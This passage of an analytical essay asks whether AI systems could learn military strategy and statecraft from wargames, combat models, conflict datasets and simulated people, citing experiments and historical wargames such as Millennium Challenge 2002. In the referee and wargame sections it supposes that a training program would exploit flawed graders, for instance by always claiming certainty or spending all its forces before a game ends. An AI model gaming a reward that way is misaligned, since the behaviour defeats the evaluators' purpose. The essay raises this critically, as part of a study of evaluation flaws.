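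Epstein's own experiment draws on wargaming, where for two centuries referees have had to rule on moves with no correct answer. It uses 378 actions from nine scripted games about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. A player proposes an action and states its chance of success, the referee turns this into a target number, and the roll of a 20-sided die determines whether the action succeeds. Epstein kept the die rolls the same and changed only the referee.

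The "rigid" method uses a rulebook to set the target for a die roll. In the "semi-rigid" method, a language model adjusts the rulebook's target, and in the "free" method the model chooses the target itself. In one case, a player claimed a 60% chance and the die showed 10. The rulebook set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Under the free method, Gemini 3.1 Pro set a target of 12 and added nothing, so the action failed.

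| Referee | Outcomes that changed when the same model ruled again |
|---|---|
| Opus 5, semi-rigid | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, semi-rigid | 6.1% |
| Opus 5, free | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, free | 13.5% |

Replacing one model with the other changed only about three percentage points more than this, a difference too small to be sure of with nine games. A panel of four models changed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but successes rose only from 271 to 279 because the changes mostly cancelled out. The success rate alone therefore doesn't show most of the disagreement.

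Random disagreement is not a serious obstacle to training. If each ruling differs from the judge's usual one with probability f, two rulings on the same plan will disagree with probability 2f(1 − f), so a 15% disagreement rate means f is about 8%. Noise at that level reduces the average difference in reward between a good plan and a bad one by about 16%, and a learner can make up for it with roughly 1.4 times as many graded plans.

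A consistent error is much worse, because a learner will find it and exploit it. Epstein's rulebook is perfectly consistent, but it sets the target at

(100 − the player's stated percentage)/5 + 1,

rounded to a whole number. A player who claims a 100% chance therefore gets a target of 1. Epstein's players followed a script, so they could not take advantage of this, but a program training under the rulebook would soon learn to claim certainty about everything. The free method treats the player's claim as just one more piece of evidence, which closes this loophole but makes the rulings less consistent.

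The models' rulings also gave little indication of when to distrust them. The panel members could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. The size of their disagreement over an action did not predict which outcomes would change. The experiment measured how much the judges disagreed, but it had no correct answers or human referees to compare their rulings with. It therefore cannot show how often the judges were right or whether their grades would reward good strategy.

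Pozniak and Sania screened the titles and abstracts of 79,954 papers and found only 12 that evaluated AI at statecraft. Seven of the 12 used stand-ins such as the board game Diplomacy. The search would have missed any secret government evaluations. Pozniak and Sania argue that foreign policy rarely has a single objective, and that defining success is partly a political act. They also note that researchers who simulate negotiations seldom measure whether an agreement lasts.

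They propose dividing the work into smaller tasks that evaluators can score. For example, evaluators could check whether a system cites its evidence accurately, notices signs of escalation, finds the risky clauses in a draft treaty, or offers legal options, including alternatives to force. Each test's designers would state in advance which parts they can score directly, which need expert judgement, and which nobody can settle. Comparing the system with officials working without it would show whether it helps.

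Developers could train a system on some of these scores, and it might do excellent staff work. But listing every reasonable option for responding to a blockade doesn't show that a system can pick the best one. Pozniak and Sania leave that choice to an accountable official, so their tests would not measure the judgement that a superhuman strategist would need most.

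## How well wargames and combat models have predicted real wars

Prussian officers simulated battles on maps in the early nineteenth century, using rules based on recent wars, and armies now have computer models as well. If these wargames and models predicted real fighting accurately, a program could practise war in them much as AlphaZero practised chess.

In a wargame, people make decisions for opposing sides, and rules or referees determine the results. A combat model is a set of equations or a program that computes the outcome of fighting from the forces and conditions, without players. Planners often use a combat model inside a wargame to determine the outcome of each fight. Validating a model means checking it against the world. In *Military History and Validation of Combat Models*, Dupuy (1990) insists that this requires real battles, because no peacetime exercise reproduces fear under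 fire.

Many practitioners reply that wargames are not meant to predict. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, calls the knowledge they produce "indicative". A game can reveal a flaw in a plan or a possible chain of cause and effect, but the real campaign will always differ from it because of thousands of small accidents. A US Army handbook, quoted in a reader's comment on Dupuy's paper, warns against using training simulations to validate war plans.

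This is a good defence when the players are people. An officer who loses a fleet to an unlucky die roll can ignore the roll and still remember that the fleet was exposed. A program that learns by self-play can't make that distinction, because its training uses every result to adjust its weights. Rubel notes that players take more risks than real commanders, partly because nothing happens after the last move. A program would learn to exploit this, for example by spending all its forces before the end.

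Rubel also describes a Naval War College game from 2000 in which a small group played the US national leadership. Under pressure from the game's directors, the group approved attacks very quickly, and the American side won decisively by striking first. The official report praised fast decision-making, but Rubel, who was watching, thought the group's behaviour was too unrealistic to support that conclusion. A program trained on this game would have learned the same wrong lesson. A training simulator has to rank plans roughly by how well they would work in reality, even if it doesn't forecast every battle correctly.

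### Lanchester's equations

During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed what became the best-known combat model. Each side loses fighters at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA.

Here A and B are the numbers on each side, and a and b measure how effective each fighter is. The quantity aA² − bB² stays constant during the battle, because its rate of change is 2aA(−bB) − 2bB(−aA) = 0. This is the square law. If 1,000 fighters meet 700 equally good ones and fight to the end, the larger side has

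√(1,000² − 700²) ≈ 714

left. If each fighter on the smaller side is twice as effective, the larger side still wins, but with only √(1,000² − 2 × 700²) ≈ 141 left.

Lanchester also had a linear law for fighting in which troops fire blindly into an area and hit more people when more are there. Under this law, aA − bB stays constant.

| Effectiveness of each of the 700 (each of the 1,000 = 1) | Square law | Linear law |
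|---|---|---|
| 1 | Larger side wins, 714 left | Larger side wins, 300 left |
| 1.7 | Larger side wins, 409 left | Smaller side wins, 112 left |
| 2 | Larger side wins, 141 left | Smaller side wins, 200 left |
| 2.1 | Smaller side wins, 118 left | Smaller side wins, 224 left |
| 2.4 | Smaller side wins, 271 left | Smaller side wins, 283 left |

A forecaster can't predict the winner of a close battle without knowing which law applies and how effective the troops are. Under the square law, raising the smaller side's effectiveness from 2 to 2.1 changes the winner.

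J. H. Engel (1954) tested the square law on the battle of Iwo Jima, where about 73,000 Americans landed against some 21,500 Japanese. The equations matched daily American strength very closely, but Engel had no daily figures for the Japanese, and he chose the two effectiveness numbers to fit the battle. Those numbers made each Japanese defender about five times as effective as each American, a ratio nobody could have calculated beforehand from a list of forces.

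Later researchers had daily records for both sides. Jerome Bracken (1995) found that the linear law fitted the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45. Ronald Fricker (1998) added air attacks and data from the whole campaign, and found that neither law fitted. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes (2004) examined both the Ardennes and the 1943 battle of Kursk, and found that several versions of the equations fitted about equally well, but none particularly well. Even with complete records of a finished battle, researchers could not establish which law had governed it.

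### Tests on past battles

Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army officer and historian, set a modest standard for a valid combat model. The model should predict the winner correctly about four times in five. Over five battles, its predicted average casualties and average rate of advance should each be within a factor of about 1.5 of the real figures.

Dupuy describes a test in the 1960s in which analysts at NATO's military headquarters in Europe ran a model called ATLAS using the forces of May 1940, when Germany overran France. The model predicted that the Allies would advance to the Rhine. After the analysts adjusted it, it predicted that the Allies would reach Berlin. The analysts concluded that the historical example was worthless because weapons had changed. Dupuy thought the model had failed because it could not represent German strategy or the difference in fighting quality between the armies.

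The Dupuy Institute's *Base of Sand problem*, a collection of articles, describes a much better test. In 1996 the institute ran its own model, the TNDM, on 76 engagements between forces of roughly battalion size. The overall result and the notes on each failure give these figures:

| Period | Engagements | Model picked the right result on its first run | Larger side won |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | 23 | 13 (57%) | 17 (74%) |
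| Second World War | 23 | 17 (74%) | 20 (87%) |
| Later wars | 30 | 22 (73%) | 14 (47%) |
| All | 76 | 52 (68%) | 51 (67%) |

Overall, the model predicted the winner of one more battle than the rule "the larger side wins" did. It did worse than the rule in both world wars and much better in later wars, where small, well-trained forces often won. This is some evidence that the model captures more than the size of each force, though the institute suspects that the battles it chose explain much of the difference between periods.

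A second run added a factor for the relative quality of the troops and got 84% right, which meets Dupuy's standard. But the institute calculated the factor from each battle's actual losses, so this was not a forecast. A planner might have guessed that the British would fight better than the Argentines in the Falklands in 1982, but would have had trouble guessing by how much. The factor ranged from 1.7 to 2.4 across four battles that those two armies fought within a few weeks.

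The model underestimated casualties, predicting average losses of 5.75% for attackers and 17.93% for defenders when the true averages were 9.50% and 26.59%. The institute found that multiplying the estimates by 2.5 corrected them for battles against the Japanese army, which put the mission far ahead of its soldiers' lives. To the institute's surprise, the same multiplier worked for Vietnamese communist forces in later wars. Modellers can therefore sometimes use a correction from one war in another, but someone has to recognise which armies it applies to.

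The TNDM is deterministic, so it repeats its mistakes, and more training in it would only reinforce a program's wrong plans. If the model's errors were random, a program could make up for the 68% hit rate by playing about eight times as many games.

Most models have had less testing than this one. In a 1991 RAND paper, *The Base of Sand Problem*, Paul Davis and Donald Blumenthal argued that the Pentagon's combat models rested on weak data and theory because their builders put more effort into software than into finding out how combat works. Dupuy Institute director Christopher Lawrence writes that several major US Army models have never been validated. He was replying to a designer of one Army game who accepted that its tactical results were wrong but thought they were good enough to separate good ideas from bad ones. The designer may be right, but only a comparison with real operations could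 show it.

### Errors in the rulebooks

A wargame's results depend on many smaller estimates, such as the chance that one tank destroys another. Curry (2020), in *Professional Wargaming*, compared declassified army games from the Cold War. For a Soviet T-62 tank firing at a stationary British Chieftain from 750 metres, they gave these chances of a kill:

| Game | Chance of a kill | Period covered |
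|---|---|---|
| British Army desert wargame | 96% | One shot |
| Firefight (US) | 69% | 40 seconds |
| Contact! (Canada) | 50% | 30 seconds |
| Dunn Kempf (US) | 6% | 30 seconds |

The highest figure is 16 times the lowest, although it covers only one shot. Under Lanchester's square law, making each of a side's tanks 16 times as effective helps it as much as having four times as many tanks. At most one of the games can have been right, but Curry doesn't compare the figures with real combat, so we can't tell which was closest.

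Some games also left out supply limits that would have decided the war. Curry calculates that until the mid-1970s Soviet divisions had too few trucks to supply an attack on Western Europe for more than about three days against determined resistance. He found no sign of this shortage in the games he could examine, though most of the large-scale ones are still secret or lost. A program trained in a game without the shortage would have practised attacks that the real divisions could not have sustained.

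Exercises on real ground are also unreliable predictors of combat. Dupuy cites the British analyst David Rowland, who compared field trials with more than 100 small battles and found that troops under real fire performed seven to ten times worse than troops in the trials.

### Forecasts before real campaigns

In *Red Flag For Joint Campaigns*, Caffrey (2004) traces most misleading wargames to five causes: a senior officer decides the result, the enemy adopts a different strategy from the one in the game, the game leaves out something decisive, it stops too early, or it covers only likely events.

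According to Caffrey, the wargame Germany played before invading the Soviet Union in 1941 predicted the campaign fairly accurately up to early November, where play ended. The Germans therefore did not foresee what winter would do to them. They also failed to allow for how quickly the Soviets would create new divisions, and most of the Soviet divisions fighting in November had not existed in June.

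Before the 1991 Gulf War, most American wargames predicted 32,000 to 36,000 coalition casualties. The coalition had roughly 1,000 killed and wounded. Caffrey says the games were wrong because they had every Iraqi unit fight to the last man, while real Iraqi soldiers surrendered in very large numbers. He relies partly on an anonymous defence contractor for this, but the explanation fits the size of the error. Two weeks before the ground attack, the political scientist John Mearsheimer wrote in the New York Times that liberating Kuwait would take less than a week, and it took about 100 hours. He based his forecast on the Iraqi army's poor quality.

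Enemies also change their plans, sometimes because the first one is failing. American games of the Pacific landings in the Second World War predicted casualties with "eerie" accuracy until the Japanese stopped defending the beaches and dug in further inland. Casualties were then several times higher than forecast. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, wargames helped the US Army see that irregular fighters would try to delay it in towns along the route, so it planned to bypass the towns. The games did not predict that the fighters would come out and attack. William Wallace, the American corps commander, said, "This is not (exactly) the enemy we wargamed against." In the games, the Iraqi army also kept fighting after Baghdad fell, so more heavy combat units were on their way when the Americans needed troops suited to an occupation.

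In February 2022 press reports said that General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, had told members of Congress that Kyiv might fall within 72 hours of a Russian invasion. Ukraine held the city, and the Russians withdrew from the area after about five weeks. The estimate may not have come from a wargame, but it had the same weakness as the 1991 casualty forecasts, which was that the result depended on how hard people would fight.

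Curry gives an earlier example from Ukraine, a commercial board game published in 2003 in which Russia sends perhaps 150,000 troops into the country and NATO immediately sends as many to oppose them. He counts this as completely wrong, because the war that began in 2014 was small and NATO sent no army. The game was partly right about the 2022 invasion. By that February, US officials were counting at least 150,000 Russian troops around Ukraine, though NATO still did not send its own.

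American, British and Ukrainian officers held eight large tabletop games before Ukraine's 2023 counter-offensive, according to the Washington Post's *Miscalculations, divisions marked offensive planning by U.S., Ukraine* (2023). In the games' best case, Ukrainian forces reached the Sea of Azov in 60 to 90 days. The real offensive gained less than 20 miles. It was a poor test of the forecast, because the Ukrainians did not follow the plan the games had tested. They attacked later than the Americans wanted and spread their forces over three directions instead of concentrating on one. They also faced deep minefields and Russian drones.

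### Millennium Challenge 2002

The most notorious wargame of recent decades was Millennium Challenge 2002, which Congress ordered and US Joint Forces Command ran in July and August 2002. The *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* gives its purpose as assessing "rapid decisive operations", a new concept for winning wars quickly. The game involved more than 13,500 service members and used computer simulation. In *Millennium Challenge*, Zenko (2015), who interviewed most of the senior officials, puts the cost at $250 million.

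The scenario was set in 2007. General B. B. Bell led the Blue side, which represented the United States. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led Red, a Gulf power that resembled Iraq or Iran. General Buck Kernan, the head of the command, promised "free play" beforehand and said that Red could win.

Blue began with an ultimatum that ended in a demand for surrender. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and decided to strike first. He knew Blue could intercept radio and telephone messages, so he sent his most sensitive orders by courier, and his airfields directed planes with flashing lights. Red then fired missiles from land, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. The attack overwhelmed Blue's defences and sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, within about ten minutes.

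Kernan told the controllers to refloat the ships because he had real troops waiting to practise a landing, and they were available for only 36 hours. Van Riper's own account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), instead says the controllers ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship, because Blue needed the others to carry on.

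From 29 July the exercise's director bypassed Van Riper and sent orders to his chief of staff. Red had to turn on its radars so that Blue could find and destroy its air defences. It was not allowed to shoot at the aircraft carrying Blue's troops or use its chemical weapons. When Blue was too weak to take four disputed islands, the controllers had Red's forces on two of them surrender. Blue also failed to find the Red commander, so the controllers supplied his location every day until Blue killed him at the scheduled time. Van Riper had given up command six days into the exercise.

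Officials announced that the exercise had validated every major concept. The command's full report, which became public years later, acknowledged that the controllers had scripted the ending. Zenko quotes the report: "This scripting ensured a blue team operational victory."

Red's opening victory also calls for caution because it came from the same simulation. A fault stopped some of Blue's simulated missiles from shooting down air-launched weapons. Van Riper reports that a retired naval officer removed every hit by those weapons and found that only one more ship would have survived. This suggests that the fault made little difference, but Van Riper took part in the exercise and had a strong interest in the answer. The finding also doesn't show that a real fleet would have lost 19 ships.

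The surprise is stronger evidence, because a capable opponent found a plan that Blue was not ready for, even though a Blue intelligence summary had mentioned in mid-July that Red was training for simultaneous strikes on a valuable ship. Human players can learn from this whether or not the exact losses were realistic, and Bell said that he did. A program would have learned from the scores. It would learn to guard against a sudden missile attack if it trained on the opening days, but training on the rest would teach it that Blue's concept always works.

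### Warnings that leaders set aside

In some famous failures, leaders had a forecast but did not use it. In 1964 senior American officials and officers played two games, SIGMA I and SIGMA II, about how to pressure North Vietnam. In the games, bombing failed to stop the North from supporting the war in the South, and the United States was drawn in further. The US government began sustained bombing in March 1965, and events followed much the same course.

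Historians often cite Japan's 1942 rehearsal for the battle of Midway as a case of cheating. In the game, American bombers from Midway sank Japanese aircraft carriers, and the umpires brought ships back. Caffrey treats this as a commander fixing the result. Rubel defends the umpires because a lucky roll had given hits to bombers in level flight, which rarely hit ships. In the real battle, level bombers from Midway hit no carriers, which supports him on this point. He criticises the planners for their response when somebody asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet while it was attacking the island. They had no good answer and did not even add more search flights. In the battle, American carriers carried out such an ambush, and their dive-bombers sank all four Japanese carriers.

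These cases count against the planners rather than against wargames as simulators. But they don't show that the games predicted the future and leaders only had to listen, because a long game produces many warnings and most of them never come true. We notice the Midway question because we know how the battle went.

### A biased sample of games

People retell the games that failed dramatically or predicted a disaster, and forget the rest. Suppose planners play 1,000 games and 60% give a roughly correct forecast. If historians retell 10% of the failures and 2% of the successes, they will describe 40 failures and 12 successes. A reader of these accounts would think games fail 77% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. Militaries create the opposite bias when they publicise their successes. Curry therefore wants researchers to compare large samples of old games with what happened later.

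Acting on a wargame's forecast can also make the forecast impossible to check. If a plan fails in a game and the planners change it, nobody finds out whether the original plan would have failed in a real war.

Wargames have done best when people could keep correcting them with results from real fighting. From 1942 Captain Gilbert Roberts and his staff in Britain used reports from convoy escorts to re-enact German submarine attacks on a floor. They worked out where the submarines must have been, devised better tactics and taught these tactics to escort commanders, then used the results at sea to improve the next games. Engineers corrected the simulator for the racing drone Swift in much the same way. Roberts could keep correcting his games because there were many similar convoy battles. Planners of a first invasion of Taiwan would have no such series of battles to learn from.

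Wargames run by AI systems still need this kind of checking against real events, which Epstein's experiment with AI referees did not attempt. Researchers could record a system's forecasts for battles that take place after its training data ends, and compare them with a simple rule such as "the larger side wins". This would be a fairer test than replaying old wars, whose outcomes are in the training data. If the rule is right 67% of the time and the system 80%, researchers would need about 95 battles for a good chance of showing that the system is better.

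## Learning from a small number of wars and crises

If nobody can build a reliable simulator of war, a program could try to learn from past wars and crises. Cicero learned to negotiate partly from records of about 40,000 games of Diplomacy. Political scientists have spent decades compiling records of real conflicts, but their main collections of wars, crises and disputes between states have at most a few thousand cases each.

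### How many cases there are

Much of this work comes from the Correlates of War project, which the American political scientist David Singer started in 1963. The project's *Inter-State Wars Codebook* (2023) defines a war between states as a conflict in which at least 1,000 combatants die in battle within twelve months. There were 95 such wars from 1816 to 2007. The project's *COW War Data, 1816* also covers civil wars and other wars involving groups without a state, which bring the total to several hundred.

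Lesser conflicts are more common. Correlates of War's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* covers cases in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. peacesciencer's *Abbreviated CoW-MID Dispute-level Data (v. 5.0)*, a copy for use in statistical software, lists 2,436 of them. The International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16* covers 512 crises, which are confrontations that raise the chance of fighting and threaten to upset relations between states. Min's (2021) *Interstate War Battle dataset (1823–2003)* records the dates and results of 1,708 battles.

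| Record | Period | Cases | Time AlphaGo Zero took to play as many games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars between states | 1816–2007 | 95 | 11 seconds |
| Crises | 1918–2021 | 512 | 1 minute |
| Battles | 1823–2003 | 1,708 | 3 minutes |
| Disputes | 1816–2014 | 2,436 | 5 minutes |

The last column uses AlphaGo Zero's average rate of 29 million games in 40 days. We can't add the rows, because a single conflict may appear as a dispute, a crisis, a war and a series of battles.

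The records also contain mistakes. Researchers who rechecked the 95 wars against the project's rules found that more than 30% needed a correction to the participants, initiator, outcome or inclusion on the list. *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Codebook* (Gibler and Miller, 2023) reports thousands of errors in the dispute data. For example, the clashes between Germany and Belgium in 1939–40 appear twice, once as a separate dispute and once as part of the Second World War.

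The outcomes, which a learning program would need as its reward, are the least reliable part of the data. Gibler and Miller found that coders were four times less likely to record a victory in the edition covering 2002–2010 than in earlier ones, and ten times less likely to record that one side yielded. They attribute the drop to a new method, in which coders worked from news stories about how disputes started and did not search for how they ended. A program trained on these outcomes might learn that threats stopped working around 2002. Gibler and Miller are not neutral, since they have argued with the project for years and offer their own dataset as a replacement, but they also warn users to be careful with the outcomes in their own version.

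### What the counts permit

Suppose a strategy wins 55% of the time and we want to tell it apart from one that wins 50%. By the usual standard, we accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of independent cases we need is

n = [(1.96√(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84√(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.50)]² ≈ 780.

This assumes we already know the second strategy wins exactly half the time. If we have to measure both, we need about 1,560 cases of each.

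Bigger differences can be detected with far fewer cases, about 190 for a strategy that wins 60% of the time and 47 for one that wins 70%. With 95 wars, the smallest success rate we could reliably distinguish from 50% is about 64%. With 512 crises it is 56%, with 2,436 disputes 53%, and with AlphaGo Zero's 29 million games 50.03%. We can therefore draw broad lessons about large effects from the historical record, but AlphaGo Zero could improve by accumulating advantages far too small to detect in that record.

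These figures also assume that a strategy works equally well in every situation, but a strategist needs to know when it works. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the enemy has nuclear weapons, an ally or a shared border, define 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of situation. The 95 wars cover at most 95 of these kinds, leaving at least 929 without an example. Testing the 55% strategy separately in each kind would take about 800,000 cases.

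A program doesn't have to treat each kind separately, though. If each condition raises or lowers the chance of success by about the same amount whatever the other nine are, the program has only ten effects to estimate, and a few hundred cases may be enough to estimate the larger ones. AlphaGo Zero also had to generalise, since it encountered most Go positions only once. But it could test its generalisations by playing more games, while a program that learns from history has to wait for the next war to test its own.

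### Related cases and old cases

The sample-size formula requires independent cases, and conflicts influence one another. The International Crisis Behavior Project identifies 39 protracted conflicts, long rivalries that can produce one crisis after another. If crises come in groups of m, and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, then n crises provide only as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

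independent ones. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, the 512 crises are worth about 233.

Older wars are also less relevant because technology and politics change. No war before 1945 shows how a government behaves when its enemy can destroy its cities in an hour. If a war's relevance halves with every 30 years of age, and the 95 wars are evenly spaced, together they count for as much as about 21 recent ones. The 30-year half-life is a guess, and it should differ by subject, because bluffing has probably changed less since 1816 than naval gunnery.

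### The wars that bargaining prevents

Wars are also an unusual sample of the disputes that might have led to war. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) argues that governments tend to settle any dispute whose outcome they can foresee, so the wars that break out depend on things nobody could foresee. The error term is the part of an outcome that a statistical model leaves unexplained.

He starts from a puzzle that the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. Suppose states A and B dispute $100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, the winner would take all the money, and fighting would cost each side $20. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each of them, so both do better with any split that gives each side more than $30. More generally, if A wins with probability p and the costs of war are c_A and c_B, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between

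100p − c_A and 100p + c_B.

The range is c_A + c_B wide whatever p is. If everybody knows that A has the stronger army, A will get a better deal, but there is still a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. Gartzke compares this to poker in which each player always holds the same cards, so nobody would bet once everybody knew who held what.

In Fearon's main explanation for war, at least one side has private information and a reason to bluff. Suppose only state B knows its cost of war, which is equally likely to be any value from $0 to $50. State A makes one demand, and B fights if accepting would leave it worse off than war.

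| A's demand | Chance of war | A's average result |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0% | $50.00 |
| $65 | 30% | $54.50 |
| $75 | 50% | $52.50 |

A's best demand is $65, which risks war because B will fight if its cost of war is below $15. If A could identify such opponents in advance, it would demand less from them and avoid war. Gartzke concludes that researchers may become good at predicting crises but will probably do little better than chance at predicting which crises turn into wars.

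His original calculation had A demand $75, which gave a 50% chance of war. Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, corrected it, because A must also consider what a war would cost A itself. If B's cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to C, and C is greater than c_A, the chance of war is

1/2 − c_A/(2C).

Gartzke had hoped to test the theory by checking whether about half of a large sample of crises led to war. The correction rules out that test because researchers seldom know either side's costs. It also allows factors known in advance to affect how often wars happen. For example, if A's cost fell from $20 to $10, the chance of war would rise from 30% to 40%. A forecaster who knew the costs could predict the rate of war, though not which disputes would end in it.

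Learning only from wars can also mislead a program. In the example, it would find that B's cost was always below $15 and might assume this was true of every opponent. It would then demand $50 and average $50 per dispute instead of $54.50. Records of crises that ended peacefully reduce this bias, but they leave out disputes that governments settled before anyone made a threat.

A would do much better if it could discover B's cost. It would demand slightly less than $50 plus that cost each time, average almost $75 and never fight. In this example, good intelligence about one opponent is more useful than any amount of data on past opponents, so an AI that excelled at reading rivals could gain a great deal without predicting wars from history.

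Gartzke's argument applies only to governments whose beliefs are right on average. If leaders are consistently overconfident, a forecaster who knows this can predict some of their wars. Gartzke also sets aside wars he thinks are rare, those that start because one side is growing stronger and can't credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. The argument is about why wars start, so the stronger army may still be likely to win once a war has begun.

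### How well statistical models forecast conflict

ViEWS, a forecasting system developed by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, predicts deaths in armed conflict month by month. In 2023 PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute, launched a competition to improve such forecasts. Thirteen teams entered 24 sets of predictions, which had to give probabilities for a range of possible death tolls instead of a single number. The organisers compared the entries with forecasts from several simple rules.

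One entry used a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to forecast deaths 3 to 14 months ahead. The scores below are averages over six past years. Lower scores are better, and a forecast scores well if its range is narrow and contains the true number of deaths.

| Forecast for each country | Average score |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 861 |
| Repeat the pattern of the past 12 months | 874 |
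| No deaths anywhere | 1,363 |
| Same number as last month, with a little random variation | 3,120 |

The transformer beat the 12-month rule by 1.4% overall, but the rule did better in four of the six years. The rule also scored better on another measure, which rewards forecasts for giving a high probability to what happened. These results come from one entry, and others may have done better. But they suggest that much of what anyone can forecast a few months ahead is that wars continue and peaceful countries stay peaceful.

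The last row scored so badly because its ranges were too narrow. It differs from the 12-month rule mainly in allowing for less variation, and its score is more than three times as high. So a large part of the skill is estimating the uncertainty correctly.

These results fit Gartzke's argument but don't confirm it, because most of the deaths occur within conflicts already under way, and many of those are civil wars. Forecasting is also only part of strategy, since a government that knows a neighbour has a 10% chance of collapsing next year still has to decide how to respond.

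### Getting more out of each war

One reply is that counting wars greatly understates the data, because a single war contains thousands of decisions, orders, messages and battles. For *Introducing ICBe*, Douglass, Scherer and colleagues (2022) had people go through short histories of 471 crises, sentence by sentence, and record who did, said or thought what. They recorded 18,783 events, or about 40 per crisis.

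Records of wars and crises are more useful for predicting an actor's next move than for learning which moves are good. Each event is an example of what somebody did in a particular situation, but all 40 events in a crisis share one outcome. A game of Go also has only one result, but a self-play program can make up for that by playing millions of games. Battles provide more results to learn from, since each has its own winner, although the side that wins them may still lose the war.

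People also disagree about what happened. When the coders described the same sentence, novices agreed on the best label 31% of the time and experts 65%. A consensus procedure raised agreement to 73%. Douglass and colleagues then used 2,020 documents about the Cuban missile crisis to identify 51 details that several accounts mention, and found only 17 of them in the short history their coders had worked from. For the 2014 crisis in Crimea and Donbas, the figure was 23 out of 30. These records would give a planner little information about what the participants were weighing up, and none about what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

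### Lessons from business and from books

Bluffing, threats and alliances are also part of business, lawsuits and family life, where there are millions of cases to learn from. But the lessons may not hold in war, where, for example, most promises between enemies can't be enforced in court the way business contracts can.

We can estimate how often a strategy works in war from a small sample of wars or from a much larger sample of something similar, such as business deals. An estimate of a success rate near 50% from 95 wars has a standard error of about five percentage points. An estimate from a million business deals has almost no random error, but it is wrong by however much the success rate in business differs from the rate in war. If a bluff works 60% of the time in business and 57% in war, the business data give the better estimate. If it works 45% of the time in war, the data from the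 95 wars are better. Nobody has measured these differences for most strategies, and measuring them precisely would require more war data than we have.

Language models can also learn from the written history in their training data, which includes memoirs, staff studies, diplomatic letters and historians' arguments about why a plan failed. A hundred books about Waterloo are of little help in estimating a win rate, because they all describe one battle and their writers knew who had won. But people rarely study history to estimate a win rate. One well-described case can teach them what can go wrong, what an opponent might want and which questions to ask.

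The small number of wars is therefore a much stronger objection to a program that learns from outcomes, as AlphaZero did, than to one that learns from explanations. In *GENSTRAT*, language models played small, unfamiliar betting games well after reading the rules, without any practice. We can't tell from 95 wars whether general reasoning models can extend this kind of understanding to war.

### Simulated people

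In Understanding AI, Lee argued that running a company or negotiating a contract depends largely on predicting other people, and that we have far too little data about what is inside their heads. Researchers have since trained models on large amounts of data on human behaviour. If these models were accurate, a program could practise against simulated people any number of times.

Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues described Centaur in *Nature* in 2025. They built it by further training a language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than specialised psychological models did. It also predicted choices well after some changes to the tasks.

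Predicting one choice at a time is easier than simulating a person. Namazova and colleagues (2025) found that when Centaur had to generate a whole series of choices by itself, its behaviour differed systematically from that of humans. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues reported that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people manage about seven. Namazova's finding is the more serious criticism for training a strategist, because Centaur would have to generate its own choices as a practice opponent.

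Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered survey questions as each person. The model's answers matched the real ones about 69% of the time. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time, so the model was 85% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers. It did less well at economic games, which are closer to strategy than a survey is because people divide money or decide whether to trust a partner. In those games, the correlation with real behaviour was 0.66, after a similar adjustment for people's inconsistency.

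Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments on Americans. Its predictions of 476 effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, including for experiments whose results could not have been in its training data, but it tended to overestimate the size of the effects. James Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT's simulated survey answers varied less than real people's and changed when the prompt was slightly different. Too little variation is a serious fault in a practice opponent, because an unusual response is often what defeats a plan.

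In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) used language models to study war. In each round, two models chose between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ended the game. The outcomes for a player, from best to worst, were attacking a passive opponent, peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. He ran 320 games with four models.

| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
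|---|---|
| Two players who don't know how long the game lasts | 65% |
| The same, but players can send messages | 42.5% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% |

These results agree with standard theories of international relations, but the models' training data presumably included those theories, so the models may partly be repeating them. Chupilkin warns against applying the results to real states. In the basic version of the game, nearly all the wars started in the first round, whereas most real disputes between states never become wars. The comparison is rough, since real states lose much more by fighting than a model does, but a planner that practised in this game would learn to expect an immediate attack. The four models also differed greatly in how often they attacked, so what the planner learned would depend on which company's model it practised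 against.

### Whether ordinary people behave like leaders in a crisis

Nearly all the data behind these simulations come from ordinary people answering surveys or playing games for small sums. Presidents and generals have more experience, face far higher stakes, and won their jobs through long competition.

The difference between leaders and the public may be smaller than it sounds. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer (2022) compared how the two groups responded to 162 treatments in experiments that had tested both, and concluded that his colleagues exaggerate the gap. A model trained on the public might therefore predict fairly well how a typical official would respond to, say, a threat from an ally compared with one from an enemy. But the questions in these experiments were also mostly hypothetical, and the officials weren't answering them during a real crisis.

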